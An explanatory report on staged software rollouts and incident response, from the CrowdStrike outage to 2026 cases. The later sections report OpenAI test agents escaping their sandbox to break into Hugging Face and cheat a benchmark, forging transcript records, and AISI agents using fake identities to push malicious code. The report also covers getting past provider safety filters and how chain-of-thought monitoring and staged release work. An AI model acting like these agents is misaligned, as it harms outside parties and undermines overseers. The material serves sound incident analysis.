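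The best measurements come from a related trade, websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) compared web traffic and attack records before and after police seized many of these sites in December 2022 and again in May 2023. Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned under new names, typically within a day, and every site seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. The new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40% after the first wave, but for six weeks at most, and the second wave hardly affected them.

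Six weeks is a long time for somebody who needs to install patches or rebuild a hospital network, though it is a small result for a long investigation if the aim is to end a criminal trade. The researchers also found signs of a slower effect in the criminals' forums, where customers had begun to worry about their safety and some sellers had given up.

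## What changed in software updates after the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024?

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty file to Windows computers that its software protected. Millions of them crashed and could not restart. The outage, which CIO Dive calls the largest IT outage in history, hit airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services, and it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion. No criminal was involved, so the court orders and takedowns used against criminals did not apply.

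### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for signs of an attack. Every so often, the company releases a new version of the sensor with new code. Between versions, it sends out small files, called Rapid Response Content, which contain patterns for the existing sensor to look for. These files let CrowdStrike react to a new method of attack without rewriting the sensor.

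CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released that February, which could watch how programs on a computer pass messages to one another. The feature's definition listed 21 fields that a pattern could refer to, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, so a pattern could refer to a twenty-first value that did not exist. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the same mismatch as a sensor that expected 20 inputs and an update that provided 21.

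For almost five months this did no harm, because every pattern had a wildcard in the twenty-first field. A wildcard matches any value, so the sensor never had to read one. One of the two patterns that CrowdStrike released on 19 July required a specific value in that field. When the sensor tried to read the twenty-first value, it read past the end of its list into memory that held other data or nothing, and crashed. Microsoft's *Windows security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) examined crash reports and found the same kind of fault in CrowdStrike's driver.

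When an ordinary program crashes, only that program closes. But part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the memory and hardware that other programs use. When kernel code makes an error like this, Windows shuts down the whole machine because continuing to run could corrupt data.

### Seventy-eight minutes

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Any Windows machine that was online during those 78 minutes and ran sensor version 7.11 or later could receive it. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. CrowdStrike's update channel reached more than a hundred times as many machines as Slammer is known to have infected, because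 it did not have to search for them and every sensor accepted the files it sent.

Withdrawing the file contained the problem by protecting machines that connected after 05:27. It did very little for machines that had already crashed, because the file was now on their disks. CrowdStrike's driver loads early in startup to catch malware that also starts early. On each restart, the driver read the bad file again and crashed, usually before the computer could go online and fetch the corrected one. A few machines fetched it in time after many restarts.

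Somebody had to repair each of the remaining machines by hand, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024). GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* says the fix was to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, the person also needed a recovery key. At fifteen minutes a machine, 8.5 million repairs would take more than two million hours, or a year's work for about a thousand people.

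CrowdStrike reported that by 29 July about 99% as many of its Windows sensors were online as before the update. That is a fast recovery, but the figure slightly overstates it because it includes sensors on machines that never crashed. The share of crashed machines that were working again must have been somewhat lower.

### Why did nobody catch it?

CrowdStrike had a careful release process, but only for the sensor's code. It ran automated and manual tests on each new version, then used a staged rollout, releasing the version to a small share of machines first and to more only if nothing broke. CrowdStrike's own staff got it first, then early adopters, then everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind.

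Rapid Response Content skipped the staged rollout. Each file went to all online sensors at once after an automatic check by the Content Validator. A hospital that had deliberately stayed two sensor versions behind still received the bad file if it ran version 7.11 or later.

In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike gives three reasons for having trusted the file: the feature had passed a stress test in March, the checker had approved the new patterns, and four earlier releases had worked. All three missed the same mistake. The checker compared the file with the definition, which wrongly specified 21 values, and the tests and earlier releases all used the wildcard. Microsoft's certification of the sensor could not have helped either, because its tests used the content files that existed at the time.

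CrowdStrike correctly pointed out that the file was configuration data, not code or a kernel driver. That probably explains why it was handled less cautiously. But bad data can crash a program as easily as bad code can, and the effect on the computer's owner was the same.

### Canaries and rings

The main reform was to release the content files in stages too. Under the new process, a file that passes its tests goes first to a small group of machines called canaries. If they keep running normally, the file goes to successively larger groups, called rings. At each ring, CrowdStrike waits and collects data on how the machines are running, and it withdraws the file if something goes wrong.

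If CrowdStrike had first sent the 19 July update to one in a thousand of the 8.5 million affected machines, those 8,500 sensors would have crashed and stopped reporting within minutes. An engineer monitoring them would have seen the failure without knowing anything about the twenty-first field. A staged rollout reveals any failure that happens soon enough on enough machines, including failures nobody thought to test for.

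The canaries would be less likely to catch a rare fault. If a file crashes one machine in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 8,500 canaries crashes is 1 − 0.9999^8500, or about 57%, and a single crash among 8,500 computers looks routine. The file would then probably spread and crash about 850 machines in all. That would be a minor problem unless those machines had something important in common, such as a program that only hospitals use. Canaries therefore have to resemble the machines that are updated after them. They also can't reveal a delayed fault. A file that crashes every machine on the first of the month will pass through all the rings if it is released the week before. This limit also matters for the staged release of AI models.

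CrowdStrike made several smaller repairs. On 25 July it added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. On 27 July it added another that compares the number of fields with the number of values whenever engineers build a new sensor. It also changed the Content Validator to reject the kind of pattern that had caused the crash, and wrote tests that put a specific value in every field. These fixes make a repeat of this failure very unlikely, and CrowdStrike could have made them beforehand with little effort.

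CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code and the whole process from development to release. Outside review is better than self-review, although CrowdStrike chose and paid the firms.

Customers can now decide when and where content files are installed. A bank might let its office laptops take a file at once but keep it off its cash machines for a day. This is sensible for the bank, but it works partly because other customers install the file first. If every customer waited, nobody would be testing the file for them, so the vendor still has to find or pay customers who are willing to install it early.

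### Can protection wait?

Releasing updates in rings leaves customers in the last ring exposed to new methods of attack for longer than those in the first. This is a drawback for Rapid Response Content, which exists because attacks change quickly. The problem may be getting worse. *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) reports Microsoft's warning that AI helps attackers find flaws and build working attacks faster, which leaves defenders less time to respond.

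The objection that staging delays protection has some force, but it was weak in this case. The file of 19 July was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and no known emergency required it everywhere within the hour. Even a short delay captures most of the benefit of staging, which comes from the first machines to receive an update. Ten minutes would have been enough to reveal a fault as blatant as this one. A worm as fast as Slammer would reach most of its victims before anyone could write an update, so staging would make little difference.

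For the middle range of attacks, which spread over hours or days, a vendor might reasonably shorten the waits between rings. But it should be reluctant to skip the first ring, because its engineers write emergency updates in a hurry and test them the least.

### What Microsoft asked of the vendors

Many people blamed Microsoft for the outage because the affected machines ran Windows, although CrowdStrike had written the faulty file. Microsoft met security vendors and government officials in September 2024, and in November it announced the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a programme to make Windows machines harder to disable and easier to recover.

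Part of the initiative gave new duties to security vendors in the Microsoft Virus Initiative, an existing programme that helps about 100 companies integrate their products with Windows. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) states that members must now test their incident response procedures, release updates gradually through deployment rings, and monitor the results. CrowdStrike's reform thus became a rule for its competitors without a new law. Vendors want their products to work well with Windows, which gives Microsoft leverage that CERT/CC never had. It is less clear how strictly Microsoft checks compliance, and the vendors' public endorsements of the duties are weak evidence.

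The second part addressed machines that could not restart. With quick machine recovery, a computer that repeatedly fails to start opens a small, separate recovery system, which goes online and looks for a fix from Microsoft. In July 2024, such a fix could have deleted CrowdStrike's file on millions of machines without anyone visiting them.

Quick machine recovery was due for general release in the summer of 2025, on by default for home editions of Windows 11. Administrators had to turn it on for the Pro and Enterprise editions. That default is understandable, because companies dislike outsiders changing their machines, but the CrowdStrike customers who had needed the fix were mostly companies. The feature also gives a single party another way to change millions of computers at once, so its fixes also need to be tried on a small number of machines first.

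### Moving out of the kernel

Staged rollouts limit how many machines a bad file reaches. Microsoft also wanted to limit the damage such a file can do by letting security products run in user mode, where ordinary programs run and can crash without bringing down the machine. Tony Anscombe of ESET, a security vendor working on the project, told CIO Dive that the outage would probably have been much less severe if CrowdStrike's Falcon process had been running in user mode.

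Vendors had reasons for running their products in the kernel, however. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* argues that, given how Windows was built, a security product needs kernel access to monitor everything, enforce its decisions, resist tampering and still run fast enough for large companies. Independent experts interviewed by CIO Dive largely agreed. Pavel Yosifovich, a specialist in the design of Windows, explained that a kernel driver is notified of a new process before the process has done anything and can kill it, whereas a user-mode program is notified afterwards, perhaps too late. Jeff Tang, a consultant, added that a user-mode security program has no more power than the malware it is trying to stop, so each can try to shut the other down. Criminals already use tools built only to disable security software.

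Microsoft responded with the Windows endpoint security platform, a set of interfaces through which Windows itself does the sensitive work. The security product runs in user mode and specifies which events Windows should report to it and what Windows should block. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) announced the platform's general release for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, after a private preview that began in 2025. The first version covers files, processes, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the system's internal list of objects. If a product or one of its rules causes trouble during startup, Windows has ways to restore the machine.

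The platform seems to meet at least part of Yosifovich's objection about timing, since products can block events as well as observe them. Whether it is fast enough and can resist interference from malware will depend on products that hardly anyone has used yet. Bitdefender and Sophos planned to deliver theirs by the end of 2026. Falcon, ESET's product and a preview of Microsoft's Defender are due in the first quarter of 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI have promised theirs by the middle of that year.

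*Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes a partial move out of the kernel by the eight vendors, which will leave them far less reliant on kernel drivers. CrowdStrike's technology chief said that the platform would "augment" the kernel-level protection that Falcon's customers already have. Anscombe had predicted such a hybrid, with some functions in the kernel and others outside it. So more than two years after the outage, Falcon still has a driver in the kernel, and its customers rely mainly on the canaries and the added checks for protection from another bad file.

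### Who would guard the kernel?

If Microsoft closed the kernel to other companies, it would decide what every rival security product could see and do while selling its own. CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates* describes the vendors that endorsed Microsoft's plans as its security rivals. A commentator in CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates Includes Ability To Run Services Outside Windows* said there might be less need for other companies' tools if Microsoft's own became strong enough. Matthew Prince, who runs the network company Cloudflare, warned regulators in August 2024 that the world would not be safer if only Microsoft could protect Windows machines effectively.

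Security vendors' access to Windows was in dispute before the outage. After the crash, a Microsoft spokesman told the *Wall Street Journal* that the company could not wall off Windows as Apple had done with its own system, because a 2009 agreement with the European Commission gave other security vendors the same access as Microsoft. This explanation was slightly self-serving, since Microsoft could also provide equal access by moving Defender out of the kernel on the same terms as everyone else. It is therefore somewhat reassuring that Defender is on the list for the new platform, but a product can use the platform and still keep its kernel driver, as Falcon does.

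There is also a security argument for keeping the kernel open to vendors. A vendor confined to Microsoft's interfaces can detect only what those interfaces expose, and has to wait for Microsoft if attackers find a method the interfaces don't cover. A fault in the shared platform could also weaken eight products at once. But one vendor's mistake in the kernel stopped 8.5 million machines. Microsoft is now keeping kernel access available while making it less necessary, which seems a fair compromise, though it gives up some of the resilience the project was meant to provide.

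### The same gap at Google and Cloudflare

Within eighteen months of the CrowdStrike outage, Google and Cloudflare had outages of much the same form. This suggests that the problem extended beyond one careless company and that CrowdStrike's reforms alone were not enough to fix it.

In May 2025 Google added a feature to the system that checks whether each request to its cloud services is allowed. It released the code region by region, but no fault appeared because the faulty part ran only when a certain kind of policy setting existed, and none did yet. On 12 June someone added such a setting with some fields left blank. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and the checking system crashed everywhere. The staged rollout had run the code without the data that would crash it, just as CrowdStrike's tests had used only a wildcard in the twenty-first field.

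Cloudflare's network carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. One of its services tries to tell human visitors from bots using a file of characteristics. Because bot operators keep changing their methods, Cloudflare regenerates this file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database's permissions caused the file to list many entries twice. This pushed the file over the fixed entry limit of the program that read it, and the program crashed. Sites across the network, including X and ChatGPT, began to show error messages.

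Cloudflare had been making the database change gradually. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so some of the files generated every five minutes were good and others bad, and the network repeatedly recovered and failed. Engineers suspected an attack, and took about three hours to find the cause and put a good file in place. A gradual change in one system had produced a file that another system sent everywhere at once, which suggests that a company has to gradually roll out what its systems produce automatically as well as what its engineers release. Repair was much easier than at CrowdStrike because the machines belonged to Cloudflare and were still running, so a new file was enough to restore service.

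Cloudflare's next outage came on 5 December, before it had finished the improvements it promised after the first. It was adjusting its filters to protect customers from a serious, newly public flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. It rolled out the first change gradually, but an internal testing tool could not handle the change, so engineers turned the tool off through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds. The new setting triggered an error that had been in the code for years, and about 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare handles failed for roughly 25 minutes.

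This second case is the best evidence on whether urgent security work should be exempt from staging. The engineers had a good reason to hurry, and they staged the change that looked risky. They also changed a minor setting on an internal tool, and they sent that change everywhere because it seemed too harmless to need canaries.

Two weeks later Cloudflare announced a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small". It would release configuration changes gradually, as it already did with software, check the network's health automatically, and restore the earlier settings if those checks failed. Programs that received a bad file would fall back on a safe default or the last good version instead of crashing. Cloudflare would also make its emergency controls less dependent on its own services, because the November outage had locked many customers out of the dashboard where they could have rerouted their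 sites.

All three companies already knew how to release software in stages. Each had left a faster channel for data and settings, for reasons that made sense at the time, and began to close it only after it had failed. The fast channel is hard to give up entirely because companies use it to withdraw bad files. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to send out its correction, and a staged release would have delayed it further.

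## How was the intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face detected and stopped?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal security test left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, to get the test answers. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI took nine days, until 20 July, to learn that its own agents were responsible, whereas CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file the morning it was released.

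OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is the fullest account of the company's side. Its inclusion of unflattering dates and decisions makes it more believable, but it is still the company's own account. Advisers OpenAI had hired, including CrowdStrike, checked the key findings. The independent investigators who studied the agents' behavior had no mandate to examine the company's response.

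### The warnings before the intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment where the agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software from an internal package server. OpenAI also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

In May, agents in training runs began using this server to leave one another messages, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet through it. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the improvised message board and noticed the forbidden internet access. Six weeks later, however, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board.

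On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders correctly traced the scan to ExploitGym agents, which were exchanging messages on the package server and using it to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test. Agents had gained administrator control of the server the day before, but nobody discovered this for another week.

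OpenAI does not explain the advice. One possible reason is that a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking, so an alert traced to the test can look like a false alarm. The responders had found the source, and their company could have switched it off.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and took it down. Responders then found that agents controlled it. On 5 July OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials, and early the next day it started a rebuilt server with the known flaws blocked. It also reported the main flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the server software. The tests resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again.

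The repair was quick and competent by the standards of ordinary security work. It closed the routes the agents had used but did not change the conditions that had led them to look for one. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The research model behind most of the intrusion was also in training while the first message board was open, and rebuilding the server could not undo what it had learned. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of that training to 11 June.

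### What Hugging Face saw

The intrusion began early on Saturday 11 July. That afternoon, the agents ran their first command on a Hugging Face server, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of machines. By Monday, they had also taken credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without outside help. Its security system uses a language model to separate real signs of trouble from daily noise, and several such signs together revealed the agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They also brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The company published its disclosure on 16 July, three days after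 cutting off the agents' access.

Hugging Face deserves most of the credit for stopping the intrusion, but it had some luck. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behavior with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that activity had already dropped on 12 July because a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same time. The investigators do not know why those runs ended. Hugging Face then shut out the remaining agents.

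The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week", which suggests the weekend had delayed its response. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends, when the decision to stop a test probably depends on whoever is on call.

Hugging Face could not find the source of the intrusion. In its disclosure, it suggested that the agents might have run on either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. The main model was actually one that OpenAI had never released. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the breach only to an "AI agent framework".

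### Filters that blocked the defenders

Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruding agents had done. It used its own AI agents for this, and first tried leading hosted models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. The filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from preparing one.

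Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. This avoided the filters, and Hugging Face didn't have to send the attack data or the stolen credentials outside the company. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

The filters hindered Hugging Face but not the agents, whose filters OpenAI had turned off for the test. The filters also hindered METR's investigators, who were working in OpenAI's offices, until OpenAI gave them a version of the model without filters.

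Hugging Face advises organizations to choose and vet, before an incident happens, a capable model that they can run on their own hardware. This advice suits a company with Hugging Face's staff and equipment better than a small hospital. Hugging Face does not argue against safeguards on hosted models, and rightly, since the same filters presumably also block many people who are preparing an attack.

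Providers could instead verify defenders in advance and relax the filters for them. OpenAI has such a programme and reports that it added Hugging Face after the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026). Responders have to prove to the provider that they are not the attackers, as the MIT group had to prove to Berkeley in 1988, and this is much easier before an emergency.

### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then, each company unknowingly held part of the evidence.

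At 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts. The alert had no visible connection with Hugging Face, because agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems had triggered it. OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. Some of these agents ran on a different research model. They had regained administrator access using stolen key material that earlier agents had left on the package server.

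During the night, responders removed the accounts that agents had created and went through files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. They found credentials for Hugging Face among the files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

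The intrusion itself apparently never set off an alarm at OpenAI that led anyone to Hugging Face. OpenAI found out about the intrusion because agents later attacked its own systems, and because it passed on credentials that it thought another company might have lost. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, Hugging Face might have spent months looking for a criminal.

OpenAI then cut off the agents in stages:

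| Date | Who acted | What they cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI | The package server and the agents' credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | The agents' access to its systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI | ExploitGym runs in progress |
| 20 July | OpenAI | New ExploitGym runs, 311 storage areas used for messages, 22 administrator accounts created by agents, and the test environment's outgoing connections |
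| By 23 July | OpenAI | All known work with the research model's family, and access to its weights |
| 25 July | OpenAI | All training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | OpenAI | A leftover version from the same family |

OpenAI took nine days after the discovery to find the last version of the model, even though the model should have been unusually easy to switch off. It ran on OpenAI's own servers, only a small number of employees used it, and no customer depended on it. On 28 July OpenAI announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research prototype, and a day later it shut down another member of the model family that it had overlooked. Developers save many versions of a model during training, so a company needs a complete list of them before it can be sure that it has turned a model off.

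The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model that powered about 5% of the agents. OpenAI kept it available and pointed out that customers get it with safeguards that the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used in OpenAI's coding product reduced the model's tendency to break into systems outside its task by more than 99%. OpenAI ran these experiments itself, and they cover only one kind of test.

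OpenAI named itself as the source of the intrusion on 21 July (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). Executives at other AI companies demanded more details, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI promised a technical report. In ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive also asks for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences. Alabama opened an investigation, according to the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026). Two members of Congress cited the case in their AI Kill Switch Act, but the bill's reporting duty would not apply to structured tests, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

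### How large was it, and who could check?

METR and Redwood Research sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the agents already on the message board and still running when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it.

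The investigators concluded that the agents were looking more for clues about how the test was scored than for answers, so that they could cheat on tasks they could not solve. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because they reasoned that helping other agents was worthwhile. No one had told them to harm Hugging Face, and harming it did not appear as a goal in their reasoning.

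The message board was as much of a problem for responders as any single agent, because agents that started later could find the plan, the tools and the stolen credentials there. Stopping a few agents would therefore have changed very little.

OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the engagement. METR states that it disclosed in the report every removal that was important to its conclusions. The investigators could not run the main research model. Their investigation did not cover the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's safeguards or its response.

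The records were also incomplete and partly false. The investigators estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of commands, which agents had planted while testing ways to fool the automatic scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications, but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyze them, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out deliberate deception by the AI analysts.

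The number of agents and messages is probably about right, since the investigators could trace a sample of messages back to the transcripts. The account of the agents' reasons is less certain because AI analysts chose many of the examples. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting and editing choices. Any investigator who can enter only by invitation will have this worry. OpenAI did, however, keep widening METR's access. It had planned a two-day visit and first provided about 285 transcripts, but eventually allowed three visits and shared about 1,300 transcripts.

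### Thirty minutes to rule out a real problem

OpenAI's new response rules depend on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The company already monitored this reasoning automatically, mainly when employees used its models for coding. It now also does so during the training and testing of its most advanced models, and aims to do so whenever a model has tools.

When a monitor flags something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, who is authorized to end the experiment. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also building ways to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and to halt every run of a given test or type of agent at once.

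A separate protocol will define which behavior requires escalation, which teams must take part, and who decides whether to pause a system, notify outsiders or allow a restart. OpenAI needed such a protocol partly because the case did not fit its existing categories. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI acknowledges that it first understood the intrusion mainly as a security issue. It later saw the cause as misalignment, in which a model pursues its task in ways its developer did not intend.

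The pause rule is the most useful of these changes because it requires responders to have a reason to let a test continue. On 27 June, the responders looked for a reason to stop the test and decided they had none. Under the new rule, "the agents are doing this as part of a test" would not have been enough to let it continue, because the scan was real.

The two half-hour limits add up to an hour. At Hugging Face, the agents took most of 13 hours to get from their first command to control of several groups of machines, so an hour would have been soon enough, though it may not be for faster agents.

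OpenAI also states that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote very openly about cheating in their reasoning and set up the new message board more than two days before they got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved its detection methods by studying this incident, so catching it in hindsight is only weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a new one. The agents in the next incident may also be less open in what they write.

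An earlier alarm would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI had a genuine alert two weeks before the breach and let the test continue. The new system may also produce many false alarms, because models cheat on tests fairly often, usually without harming anyone. Staff who have paused expensive research for several false alarms will be tempted to clear the next alert quickly. OpenAI's report doesn't give a false alarm rate, and the company can relax its internal rule when a deadline approaches.

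### A second case at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident a week after OpenAI's disclosure. On the morning of 28 July, its monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

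Within an hour of the alert, the institute ended all the test runs and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models. It later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the people they had contacted.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a project's maintainer to accept its malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

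The institute stopped its agents much faster than OpenAI did, though it had far fewer to stop. It was slower to notice them. The behavior began on 25 July, three days before the alert, and the alert came from general network monitoring rather than anything built to watch the test. An agent that had not used Tor might have continued longer.

The institute had deliberately given these agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters, so they had not escaped. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it had also not told them explicitly what they must not do on the internet. The institute acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider open access as models improved. OpenAI's disclosure had appeared four days before the first of these actions, which left enough time to close the internet connection if the institute had seen OpenAI's trouble as a warning about its own tests.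 It has since decided to require a justification each time it gives agents internet access, and to introduce monitoring that can block an action while a test is running.

### Which of the six steps worked?

| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Worked, by 13 July | Failed for the intrusion, despite warnings from May onwards |
| Find the source | Failed until OpenAI called | Worked on 20 July, with Hugging Face's help |
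| Find a chokepoint | Worked for its own systems | Worked: it could stop the tests and the models |
| Have the authority to use it | Worked for its own systems only | Existed, but nobody used it on 27 June |
| Act soon enough | Partly: agents had already copied code and credentials | Failed: it stopped the tests six days after the intrusion had ended |
| Clean up and learn | Worked within days, as far as anyone knows | Failed after 5 July, and went much better after 20 July |

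Hugging Face failed to find the source of the intrusion for much the same reason as in earlier cases. It could see what the agents did on its own machines, but not who was running them. It published an account within days, but OpenAI, which could have recognised the agents as its own, read the account as a worried customer would.

The authority step failed even though OpenAI, unlike the Conficker Working Group or the police, needed nobody's permission to act, because it owned the servers, the models and the test. That authority is of little use at a weekend if the people on call are unsure whether they may use it, or expect to have to justify using it afterwards. OpenAI's new protocol has to spell out who may pause a test, which suggests that this was not clear enough in June.

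## Would staged release catch a misbehaving AI model?

CrowdStrike now releases its content files in stages, and AI developers do something similar with their models. For a staged rollout to work, a fault has to appear in a small sample, appear soon, be visible when it appears, and be reversible. CrowdStrike's faulty file would have met the first three conditions easily, but it failed the fourth because people had to repair the crashed machines by hand.

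By contrast, the developer of a hosted AI model can withdraw it without touching anyone's computer, but the model's faults may be rare, slow to appear and hard to recognise. Staged release would probably catch a model that misbehaves often and openly, but is much less likely to catch one that misbehaves once in a million tasks.

### How small can the sample be?

A fault that crashes every machine shows up on the first one. Suppose instead that a model misbehaves at random in one task out of a million. The chance that n tasks all go well is (1 − 0.000001)^n, which falls to 5% when n reaches about three million. A developer would therefore need to monitor about three million tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. For any rare fault, the number of tasks needed is roughly three divided by the fault's rate. If monitoring misses half the cases, that number doubles.

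The table assumes that a model will handle ten million tasks a day after full release, and that the first stage gets 1% of that number.

| Fault rate | Tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Time in the first stage | Time if monitoring misses half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 30 days | 60 days |

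After full release, the model would complete three million tasks in about seven hours. The developer would learn of the fault much sooner, but the model would also misbehave about ten times a day.

Faults this rare do occur. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published a safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. Automated monitoring of the model's use inside the company found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single responses by the model), and clearly dishonest behavior in fewer than 0.0002%, or two in a million. The true rates may be higher, because the monitoring may have missed some cases. In one case an early version edited files that it had no permission to change, then kept the edits out of the files' history. In September Anthropic reported that a successor, Mythos 5.1, had worked around safety checks,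 also in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

One case may be enough, however, because a transcript of an agent hiding its edits would alarm anyone who read it.

Developers can also try to forecast rare faults from small samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the chance that a model would give a harmful answer to each test question in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A question may have a tiny chance of this even if every answer so far has been harmless. They found that the highest of these chances rises predictably with the number of questions. Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 10^4 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10^3 chance. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter again with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 questions, a chance of about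 1 in 180, and about 1.7 at 100,000 questions, a chance of about 1 in 50.

Researchers used 900 questions to forecast how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to the riskiest of 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is useful, but the method assumes that the test questions resemble the ones people will ask later, and it extrapolates from only the ten riskiest test questions. Making such estimates for an agent's tasks, which can last for hours, would also cost far more than for single questions.

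*PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of a rare behavior on demand. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of running the model until it produces enough real examples and then training it on them. With a one-in-a-million fault, the main difficulty is finding those examples.

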